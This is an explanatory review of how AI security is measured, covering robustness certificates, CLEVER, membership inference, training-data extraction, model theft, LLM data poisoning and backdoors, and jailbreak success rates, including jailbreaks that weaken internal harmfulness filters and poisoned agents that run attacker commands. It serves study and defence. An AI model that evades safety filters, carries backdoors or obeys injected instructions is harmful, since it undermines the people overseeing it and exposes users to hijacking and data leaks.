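The gap between a single model's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack is hard to find, because papers often use different norms for the two. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) found that its model's accuracy under attack was well above its certified accuracy at small budgets. But it measured accuracy under attack in L∞ and certified accuracy in L2, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

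Extra training data helps certified models too. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on these networks, reports that adding generated images has raised certified accuracy by up to eight points. In one study it cites, each doubling of the training set added about five points, so the amount of data needed for further gains grows quickly. Adversarial training also requires a lot of computation. The current CIFAR-10 record of 74% accuracy under attack took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and the review cites a projection that reaching about 90% would take around 10³⁰.

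A certificate also covers only changes within its budget, so it doesn't cover stickers on road signs. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether certified models are secure, argues that certification needs much more work before people can rely on it to protect deployed AI systems.

### CLEVER

Other researchers have given up the guarantee and tried to estimate the radius. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates the Lipschitz constant only in the area around each picture. For a picture and a particular wrong label, it works like this:

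1. Choose random points near the picture and calculate how steeply the right label's lead over the wrong one changes at each of them.
2. Do this in 500 batches of 1,024 points and keep the steepest slope from each batch.
3. Fit a statistical distribution for extreme values to the 500 slopes. Its upper end is an estimate of the steepest slope anywhere nearby.
4. Divide the lead by that slope.

If any wrong label will do for the attacker, the score is the smallest result over all the wrong labels.

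CLEVER does not depend on any attack, but it is not necessarily cheaper than one. The procedure needs 512,000 gradients for each picture and wrong label. The attack that Weng and colleagues compared it with, which searches for the smallest change that fools a model, ran for 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. These are their averages for four CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Smallest L2 change found by the attack | CLEVER score |
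|---|---|---|
| Simple network with one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| Convolutional network | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| The same, with defensive distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| The same, with bounded activations | 0.159 | 0.045 |

CLEVER ranks the networks in nearly the same order as the attack does, swapping only the top two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. For four networks that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation calculated from the same paper's figures is only 0.4. Four networks are too few to support a firm conclusion from either correlation.

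If CLEVER were a true lower bound, it could never be larger than the size of a change that fools the model. On two ImageNet networks, it was larger for at most 4% of pictures, but on a third, Inception-v3, it was larger for 15% to 25%, depending on which wrong label the attack targeted. Weng and colleagues point out that in those cases it was usually not much larger.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He imagined a vulnerable network with an added step that rounds every input to one of 255 levels. The rounding would barely affect the network's answers, but it would make the network's output flat almost everywhere. CLEVER would then measure a slope of zero at nearly every random point and rate the network as extremely robust. Rounding inside the computer can unintentionally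 have a similar effect, and CLEVER gives no warning of it. Goodfellow concluded that CLEVER has the same weakness as the attacks it was meant to replace.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is a white-box tool for people who know how their network works, so they can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step were not there. Weng and colleagues tried this on an ImageNet network, using the class the network ranked second as the wrong label. The average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so these steps no longer made the network look more robust.

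The reply deals with masking that the tester knows about, but Goodfellow had already accepted that a tester who knew about the staircase could remove it. His point about unnoticed masking still stands, and it matters more because a network with such masking would get a good score.

*GF-Score* (2026) describes a newer score, the GREAT Score (2024), which needs only a classifier's outputs, not its gradients. It uses a generative model to represent the kind of pictures the classifier will see, and it ranks models much as RobustBench does. *GF-Score* calculated the GREAT Score separately for each class in 17 CIFAR-10 models and found that cats were consistently the most vulnerable. Models with better overall scores tended to have larger differences between their strongest and weakest classes, and a single average doesn't show these differences.

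### Margins, gradients and flatness

Several other scores are simpler to compute. The margin on its own takes one run of the model. In a linear classifier with two classes, a picture's distance from the decision boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. The numerator is the margin and the denominator is the same for every picture, so margins rank pictures exactly by how easy they are to attack. Deep networks for which this ranking also holds are called margin-consistent. The operator of such a network could use the margin to flag fragile answers without attacking each picture.

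Margins are less suitable for comparing models, because multiplying all of a model's logits by ten would make every margin ten times as large without moving the decision boundary.

The input-gradient norm is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the picture. A small gradient suggests that small changes to it do little harm, but gradient masking also makes gradients small.

Flatness is about changes to the model's parameters, not the picture. A model is at a flat minimum if small changes to its parameters hardly raise the loss. Researchers expect such models to do better on new pictures, because the loss on new pictures is like a slightly shifted version of the loss on the training pictures, and a small shift makes little difference at a flat minimum.

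### A test on 1,344 models

Each of these scores has some theory behind it, and most have performed well in a small experiment. Kim, Park and colleagues ran a much larger one in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023). They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 models with every combination of eight settings, including the network's design, the training method and whether training stopped early. Some models had no adversarial training. For each model, they calculated a range of scores on the training images, then attacked it with ten steps of PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The study therefore compared the scores with the results of a laboratory attack and did not test whether they predict attacks on systems in use.

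They wanted to predict the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training pictures minus robust accuracy on the test pictures. They also calculated how well each score predicts robust accuracy on the test pictures. Both comparisons use Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Each pair of models counts as 1 if the score and the outcome put them in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and τ is the average over all pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order.

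| Score, calculated on training pictures | Needs an attack? | τ with the gap | τ with test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on attacked pictures | Yes | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Loss on attacked pictures | Yes | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Input-gradient norm | No | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Sharpness (the opposite of flatness), average case | Yes | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Margin on ordinary pictures | No | 0.24 | −0.14 |
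| Local Lipschitz estimate | Yes | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Boundary thickness | Yes | −0.02 | 0.32 |

Boundary thickness, the worst predictor of the gap, measures the width of the zone where the model's predictions are uncertain between a picture and its attacked version. The two best predictors require attacking the training pictures first, so they cannot replace an attack.

Their high correlations also follow partly from how the gap is defined, as robust accuracy on the training pictures minus robust accuracy on the test pictures. A model with large margins on attacked training pictures has, almost by definition, high robust accuracy on those pictures. Some models reached 100% on the training pictures, but none exceeded 65% on the test pictures, so any model with a perfect training score had a gap of at least 35 points.

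A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is robust, because a model that fails under attack on every training and test picture has a gap of zero. This explains how large margins on attacked pictures can go with both a larger gap and better test results. Someone choosing a model needs the last column of the table, where the two scores that need no attack do badly. Models with larger margins on ordinary pictures were, if anything, slightly less robust.

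Predicting test results was harder still among models that already had some robustness. Kim and colleagues fitted formulas that combined the loss on attacked training pictures with one other score. The formulas explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap, but at most 48% of the variation in test robust accuracy.

The correlations also varied widely across training setups. When only the use of early stopping changed and the other seven settings were fixed, the best score's average τ with the gap was 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Some of that spread arises because comparing two models can only give a τ of 1, −1 or, in a tie, 0. But it also means that the score often ranks two similar models in the wrong order. Kim and colleagues warn against claiming that one model is better than another because it has a better score.

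Some scores predict the gap only within one family of models. Boundary thickness was a strong predictor among models with the most basic kind of adversarial training, the kind tested in the paper that proposed the score. The correlation disappeared when Kim and colleagues added models with two other kinds of adversarial training. The input-gradient norm was more consistent, correlating with the gap both among models with similar losses on attacked pictures and among more than 100 published models from RobustBench.

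### The disagreement about flatness

Two years earlier, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, had found a much stronger result for flatness. They made ten random changes to a model's parameters, attacked it after each one, and measured the average rise in loss on attacked pictures. Across their CIFAR-10 models, the Pearson correlation between this rise and the loss on attacked test pictures was 0.85. When they searched for the most harmful parameter change instead of using random ones, the correlation was 0.54.

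Kim and colleagues tested the average-case version and found a τ of −0.42 with test robust accuracy. Both studies found that flatter models are more robust. Their correlations differ in size partly because they used different statistics. For normally distributed data, τ is (2/π)arcsin(r), so a Pearson correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a τ of about 0.65.

The two studies do disagree about the gap. Stutz and colleagues found that flatter models had smaller gaps, while Kim and colleagues found that they had larger ones. This is probably partly because they chose different models. Stutz and colleagues studied variants of adversarial training, mostly on one network design, whereas Kim and colleagues included undefended models, which have almost no gap because they fail on training and test pictures alike. When Kim and colleagues left out models with a high loss on attacked training pictures,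 the correlation between sharpness and the gap shrank from −0.36 to −0.15 but stayed negative, so the choice of models does not fully explain the disagreement. The two studies also defined the gap differently, one by loss and the other by accuracy.

Flatness would not be a good way to choose a model even with the correlation of 0.85. In Stutz and colleagues' table of 19 training methods, Entropy-SGD had the flattest result but came tenth for robustness. AutoAttack fooled it on 58.6% of test pictures, compared with 48.9% for the best method. Computing the flatness score also requires attacking each model again after every change to its parameters, which takes longer than attacking it once and counting the errors.

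### Harmfulness scores inside language models

A similar shortcut for language models is to score how harmful a prompt seems from the model's internal signals as it processes the prompt, before it generates any text. A filter can then block prompts with high scores. Researchers usually test whether these scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the scores also predict which jailbreaks will work.

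They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each both plain and inside a jailbreak wrapper, which is text meant to stop the model from refusing. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful. To score the prompts, they trained a classifier on Llama's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of a text influences the others.

Their main statistic, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC for separating harmful requests from harmless ones was 0.936 with plain prompts and 0.803 with wrapped ones. The wrappers raised the number of successful attacks from 5 to 27 of the 100 harmful goals, even though they made the attacks look less harmful to the classifier.

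Luo and colleagues then compared the 27 wrapped requests that worked with the 73 that failed. The AUROC was 0.220, so a successful jailbreak scored lower than a failed one about 78% of the time. A filter set to block roughly 5% of harmless prompts stopped 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that worked. This was still better than blocking prompts at random, but it only reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23, a much smaller drop than one would expect from the filter's AUROC of 0.803.

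One possible explanation, which Luo and colleagues treat as a hypothesis, is that a wrapper works partly by weakening the signals that the classifier learned to associate with harm. The problem does not seem specific to their way of reading the model, because four other internal measurements gave AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248 on the same task.

The reversal did not always appear. When the test was repeated with every combination of three models' scores and three models' answers, the score was clearly worse than guessing in six of the nine cases and could not be distinguished from guessing in the other three. With seven stronger attacks on Llama, the results ranged from clearly reversed to roughly chance. There were often few successes, with only ten for one model, and the automated judges often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

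The internal signals do contain information about whether a jailbreak succeeds. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on whether each jailbreak had worked, instead of on whether the request was harmful, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped harmful requests. The AUROC fell to 0.875 on a type of wrapper left out of training and to 0.725 on prompts from another dataset, WildJailbreak. Even a score trained on jailbreak success would therefore need a new test for each model and each new kind of attack.

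## Metrics for data leakage, model theft and poisoning

In the tests described so far, the attacker wanted a wrong label or a harmful answer. Other attackers want to find out what data a model was trained on, copy the model, or tamper with what it learns, and these goals require different metrics.

### Membership inference

To test a membership inference attack, researchers train a model on half of a dataset. They then run the attack on records from both halves to guess which ones the model trained on. Many papers report the share of correct guesses, which would be 50% for a coin toss.

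Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that average accuracy is a poor measure of privacy. They imagine one attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else, and another that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both are 50.05% accurate, but the first reliably exposes some people while the second is practically useless.

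Models usually have a lower loss on records they trained on, so the simplest membership inference attack labels every record with a loss below some threshold as training data. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, this attack was right about 60% of the time. But of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable, only 48% were in the training data. None of the 1% with the highest loss were. The attack could therefore reliably identify some pictures that were not in the training data, but attackers rarely want to know that.

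Carlini and colleagues therefore fix the false positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly flagged, at a very low value such as 0.1%. They then report the true positive rate, which is the share of members flagged. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Correct guesses | True positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% |
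| A separate loss threshold for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Confident guesses about outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The first three attacks are in exactly the opposite order in the two columns.

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), accounts for some pictures being easy even for models that have never seen them. The attacker trains many models, half with the record in question and half without, and fits a normal distribution to each group's confidence on that record. LiRA then checks which distribution better fits the confidence of the model under attack. In this test, the attacker trained 256 of these additional models. *LeakBoost* (2026), which proposes a newer attack, describes reporting results at low false positive rates as the convention in recent work.

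The share of flagged people who are members also depends on how common members are among those checked. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If half of the people it checks are members, 99% of those it flags are members. If only one in 1,000 is a member, about 9% of those it flags are.

### The privacy audit bound

The same two rates can test a claim that a training method is differentially private. Differential privacy guarantees that including or leaving out one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Here ε is the privacy loss, not the perturbation budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy.

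One possible outcome is that the attack flags a particular record. If the record was in the training data, the probability of this is the true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). The guarantee therefore requires

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

With a TPR of 10%, an FPR of 0.1% and δ = 0, ε is at least ln(100), or about 4.6. This result would contradict a company's promise of an ε of 2, which allows a TPR of at most 0.74% at that FPR.

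Different points on the same attack's ROC curve give different lower bounds on ε. LiRA's 8.4% in the table gives an ε of at least 4.4. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA found 2.2% of members, which gives an ε of at least 7.7. But the test had 25,000 non-members in each of ten repetitions, so 0.001% is only two or three false alarms in total. An auditor should put confidence limits on the true and false positive rates before relying on the bound.

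A weak attack's failure doesn't show that a model is private. The single loss threshold found no members at a 0.1% false positive rate, so it gives no bound on leakage at that rate. LiRA shows that the same kind of model does leak.

### Which models and records are exposed

Overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data, takes much less computation to measure but is an unreliable predictor of exposure. Carlini and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with larger gaps tended to be more exposed, but some models with identical gaps differed in exposure by a factor of 100. More accurate models also tended to be more exposed, so good performance on new data is not evidence of privacy.

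Unusual records are at more risk than typical ones, so an average over all records can hide a high risk to a few. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual pictures to the training data and measured how much including each one changed the models' confidence. The change was largest for pictures with random wrong labels. It was smaller for correctly labelled pictures from a slightly different source, but still larger than for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

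Strong membership inference attacks on language models take a lot of computation because the attacker has to train many comparable models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran LiRA with 128 comparison models at a time. When each text was used once in training, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across six model sizes and did not consistently rise or fall with size.

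Training on the same data repeatedly made the attack work better. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack had an AUROC of 0.620 after one pass through the training data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. Against a larger model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes.

Some earlier studies reported an AUROC of about 0.8 with attacks that needed much less compute. Hayes and colleagues point out that those studies used texts from before a model's training cut-off date as members and newer texts as non-members. An attack could do well just by telling old text from new.

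AUROC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates, and Carlini and colleagues criticise it for that reason. A value below 0.7 does not rule out serious exposure for a few records. A stronger attack than LiRA may exist, so the results don't set a strict limit on what an attacker could learn.

Easily measured properties of a text were only a rough guide to how exposed it was. Longer texts and those used late in training were more at risk. But Hayes and colleagues found that the chance of LiRA correctly flagging a given member varied between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 14 percentage points. For many texts the chance was close to 50%, so a different training order could reverse LiRA's guess.

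Neither study attacked a commercial service. Carlini and colleagues came closest by testing published CIFAR-10 classifiers that other people had trained. LiRA identified about 5% of one classifier's training images at a 0.1% false positive rate. With a commercial language model, it may not be clear what counts as a member of the training data. Rando and colleagues note that the data may cover most of the internet, with no clear boundaries between records, and that the same content can appear in many places.

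### Data extraction

A data extraction attack tries to recover the text of a training record, not just confirm that the model trained on it. The usual test splits a training text into a beginning and a continuation, often of 50 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). The tester gives the model the beginning and checks whether it produces the exact continuation. The model picks the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding), so it always produces the same output and the tester tries only once.

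Most chatbots, however, choose tokens partly at random, and a user can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate the probability q that a single random answer is the exact continuation. The chance of getting it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To have at least a probability p of success, an attacker needs

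n ≥ ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q)

tries. The measure doesn't require n actual tries, because the tester can find q by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token of the continuation. That takes one run of the model, so it costs no more than the greedy test.

The greedy test can miss memorised text. In one example, Pythia 12B, an open language model, ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of a continuation but second for the 37th. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. With random sampling, the model produced the whole continuation with a probability of 16.2%, so by the formula an attacker would need four tries for a 50% chance of getting it and 14 for a 90% chance.

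Hayes and colleagues measured this on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is in Pythia's training data:

| Model | Extracted by one greedy try | Maximum with repeated random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The last column is an upper limit on what an attacker could extract. The sampling drew only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so some continuations could never appear, however many times the attacker tried. A realistic attacker would extract less. With 500,000 tries per email, 4.4% of the emails would each have at least a 90% chance of appearing in Pythia 2.8B's output.

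With enough tries, a model might also produce a text it has not memorised. Hayes and colleagues checked this with emails that were not in the training data. Even with 500,000 tries each, only 0.3% of these emails reached a 90% chance of being produced, so luck explains little of the 4.4%. However, these emails came from a spam collection and may have been harder to produce for reasons other than their absence from the training data.

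The greedy test can also overstate how much users could extract from a service that allows only a few tries. For Pythia 2.8B, an attacker would need about 17 tries per email to have an even chance of recovering 1.3% of them, and about 169 tries for near certainty.

The choice of measure can change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B on the greedy test, but at the same p it leaked less on the probabilistic measure for every number of tries (n). Hayes and colleagues don't recommend particular values of n and p, because the acceptable risk depends on the data. A small chance of leaking a stock phrase hardly matters, but the same chance of leaking a credit card number does, because a thief can check which of many answers is real.

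*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same measure to diffusion language models, which do not have to generate text from left to right.

Records exposed to membership inference are not necessarily easy to extract. In their later membership study, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly identified as members of the training set, of which 713 really were. Even the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 tries to have a 90% chance of extracting it. A company that tested for only one of these risks could miss the other.

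Developers publish extraction rates for models that people use. Hayes and colleagues cite the technical reports for Gemini and Llama as examples that rely on the greedy test. These rates come from laboratory tests that assume the attacker already has the beginning of the text. They don't measure how often people have tried or managed to extract data from these models.

### Model theft

A thief who copies a model by sending it queries may want the copy for different reasons, and there is a metric for each:

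- **Agreement** is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, whether or not the answer is right.
- **Task accuracy** is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the right answer.
- **Query cost** is the number of queries, or the amount of money, needed to reach a chosen level of agreement or accuracy.

These metrics can rank two copies differently. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test pictures correctly, and two thieves copy it. The figures are invented:

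| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the original, when the original is right | 88 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Same answer as the original, when the original is wrong | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Right answer, when the original is wrong | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Agreement | 96% | 88% |
| Task accuracy | 88% | 95% |
| Queries used | 50,000 | 1,000 |

Copy B could do better than the original if, for example, the thief also had a good set of labelled pictures. Someone who wants to sell a rival service would prefer copy B because it is cheaper and more accurate. Someone preparing a transfer attack would probably prefer copy A because it makes most of the original's mistakes.

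Accuracy alone is a poor measure of agreement. Two models that each get 90% of inputs right could agree on every input or on as few as 80%, depending on how many mistakes they share. Agreement also depends on the test inputs. A copy might match the original on ordinary pictures but not near the original's decision boundaries, where a transfer attack relies on the match.

What counts as the same answer is harder to define for language models. A model that samples its answers at random may give different answers to the same question, so a tester should first measure how often the original gives the same answer twice. A copy that matches the original 70% of the time is nearly perfect if the original matches itself only 72% of the time.

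The number of queries needed to copy a model is meaningful only for a stated level of agreement between the copy and the original, because the last few percentage points of agreement may take far more queries than the first 80. It also depends on what the service returns, since the probability of every label gives an attacker more information than a label alone.

The evidence from real products comes from researchers' demonstrations, such as one in which they built a surrogate of Proofpoint's email protection and used it to get past the actual product. This tested the copy's usefulness to an attacker more directly than an agreement score would have. But another company can't work out from one successful theft how many queries its own model could withstand.

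### Poisoning and backdoors

The traditional measure of poisoning is how much accuracy a model loses. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reviews attacks that reduce accuracy. These attacks usually assume that the attacker controls less than 30% of the training data. In one attack, changing the labels of training examples multiplied a classifier's errors by 6 on handwritten digits and by 4.5 on spam.

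Lost accuracy is no use for finding a backdoor, because a good backdoor leaves the model working normally until the trigger appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used three measures for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German:

- The attack success rate was the share of answers that switched to German when the prompt contained the trigger.
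- Clean accuracy was the share that stayed in English when it did not.
- Near-trigger accuracy was the share that stayed in English when the prompt contained something similar to the trigger.

The attacker wants all three to be high. A developer who tests only clean accuracy would see nothing wrong.

Another measure is the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Researchers had usually expressed this as a percentage of the training data, which suggests that large models are hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly and colleagues tested that idea by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

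The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'. The attack failed with 100 documents.

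The number of poisoned documents needed for this backdoor is therefore somewhere between 100 and 250. The charts in Anthropic's summary of the study give no sign that it rises with model size, although a count of successes alone might not show a doubling between the smallest and largest models. The smallest models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the two largest sizes after about 100 to 125.

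Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same pattern for poisoning that makes a model leak its fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate of near-verbatim extraction from one model stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

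Anthropic cautions that the main finding may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the German experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor that made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker would survive later training. They poisoned only the initial training data and then put the models through three stages of clean training. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if it worked at least once in 32 tries. For their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data gave a success rate of 92.7% when the trigger was ordinary text likely to occur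 in the victim's own requests, and 10.5% when it was a rare string.

For the rare string, they also tried smaller amounts of poison:

| Share of training data poisoned | Approximate number of documents | Prompts on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

These are single training runs, and the results are noisy. The 20.0% is one of the three runs behind the 10.5% average, and the attack worked slightly more often with 2,500 documents than with 50,000. Still, 2,500 documents had only a slight effect here, and 250 were enough to produce gibberish, so 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. The experiment does not show whether the number needed for this backdoor grows with the amount of training data, because the training set was the same size throughout.

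General damage to a model depends instead on the share of its training data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted training data raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The increase was roughly C × sᵃ, where s is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If C and a stayed the same, 250 corrupted documents would do less general damage in a larger training set. Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data therefore depends on the attacker's goal.

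Attackers have tried to poison systems in use. They have aimed millions of emails at Gmail's spam filter, for example, but that number doesn't measure how often the attempts succeeded. Souly and colleagues put backdoors into GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, but they poisoned only their own customised version, not the one other customers used.

For a model trained on the public web, the attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training set. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found poisoned content can get through realistic systems for collecting web text. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the training data is an attacker's main difficulty, rather than the number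 of documents needed, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer.

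## Attack success rates for language models and the number of attempts

A user who wants a language model to repeat its training data or answer a harmful request can ask more than once. The success rate of a jailbreak or prompt injection therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows, and two tests of the same model can give very different rates for this reason alone.

### From responses to a rate

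A test of this kind has five parts:

1. A set of goals, such as 100 harmful requests, or 40 tasks in which hidden text tries to make an assistant send out private data.
2. An attack, which turns each goal into one or more inputs.
3. The model's responses to those inputs.
4. A judge's verdict on each response.
5. A rule for combining the verdicts into one number.

The rule can matter as much as the attack. This invented example has four goals, and the results of different attempts are independent of each other:

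| Goal | One attempt works | At least one of 10 works | All 10 work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 35% |
| B | 20% | 89% | 0% |
| C | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 28% | 52% | 9% |

The same attack on the same model has a success rate of 28%, 52% or 9%.

The right success rate to use depends on the attacker. The best-of-k rate, the share of goals reached at least once in k attempts, suits an attacker who can keep asking a chatbot and needs only one success. It assumes that the attacker can tell which attempt worked, which is easy if the goal was to make an assistant send an email, but harder if it was to get technical instructions that the attacker can't check.

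The single-attempt rate is more useful for an injection on a public web page, which many people's AI agents may each read once. Anthropic warns about such attacks in the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.5. If the injection works on 1% of readings and 10,000 agents read the page, it will hijack about 100 of them.

### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. The true quantity behind it, the estimand, is the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. They define that threat model in three parts:

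- **The success criterion** determines which responses count as harmful. It is what an infallible expert would decide, not what the judge in the test decides.
- **The goal distribution** describes which harmful requests are of interest and how common each one is.
- **The conditions** are what the attacker knows, can use and can spend, including whether they prepare the attack on the target model or on another one.

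The last part of the definition is the rule for combining verdicts. A real test uses a list of prompts in place of the goal distribution and a judge in place of the expert.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities they are meant to estimate are comparable. The second is that each rate measures its intended quantity accurately, which faulty prompts or judges can prevent.

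Chouldechova and colleagues found that published jailbreak comparisons often fail the first condition, and that papers frequently don't explain how they calculated their rates. A medical trial would fail it in the same way if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Recruiting more patients would not help, because the two rates would still measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues' argument applies only to comparing rates. One successful attack is enough for a tester who just wants to know whether a weakness exists.

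### One response compared with 392

As with data extraction, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, each with chance p, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. In 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of working at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main case study is a 2023 paper in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their new method, Generation Exploitation, with an established white-box attack called GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words, while GCG adds an optimised string to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 0.89 and GCG had one of 0.31. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more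 effective.

The Generation Exploitation tests collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled only on that one. The GCG tests refined the string over 500 steps and then collected a single response. The 0.89 success rate for Generation Exploitation is therefore roughly a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 for GCG is a single-response rate.

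By the formula, a method that succeeded in only 0.56% of responses to each request would also score 0.89 with 392 responses. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using strings it produced during its search.

They also checked whether some settings really make a model more vulnerable. They gave Llama 2's 7B and 13B chat models the same 100 requests Huang's team had used, and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The single-response success rate stayed at about 20% under almost all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

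A higher temperature can raise the best-of-49 rate without raising the single-response rate, because it spreads the successes over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature, two requests out of ten always get a harmful answer and the other eight never do. The single-response rate and the best-of-49 rate are then both 20%. If a higher temperature gives every request a 20% chance of a harmful answer on each try, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. The real change was in the same direction but less extreme. Some requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally, which is enough when there are 49 tries.

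### Asking again without a jailbreak

If repetition alone can raise a success rate this much, some of the increase attributed to jailbreaks may come from the number of attempts. In 2024, Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 attempts per request, against a baseline of the original request with no jailbreak and only one attempt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best jailbreak scored 0.88 ± 0.04.

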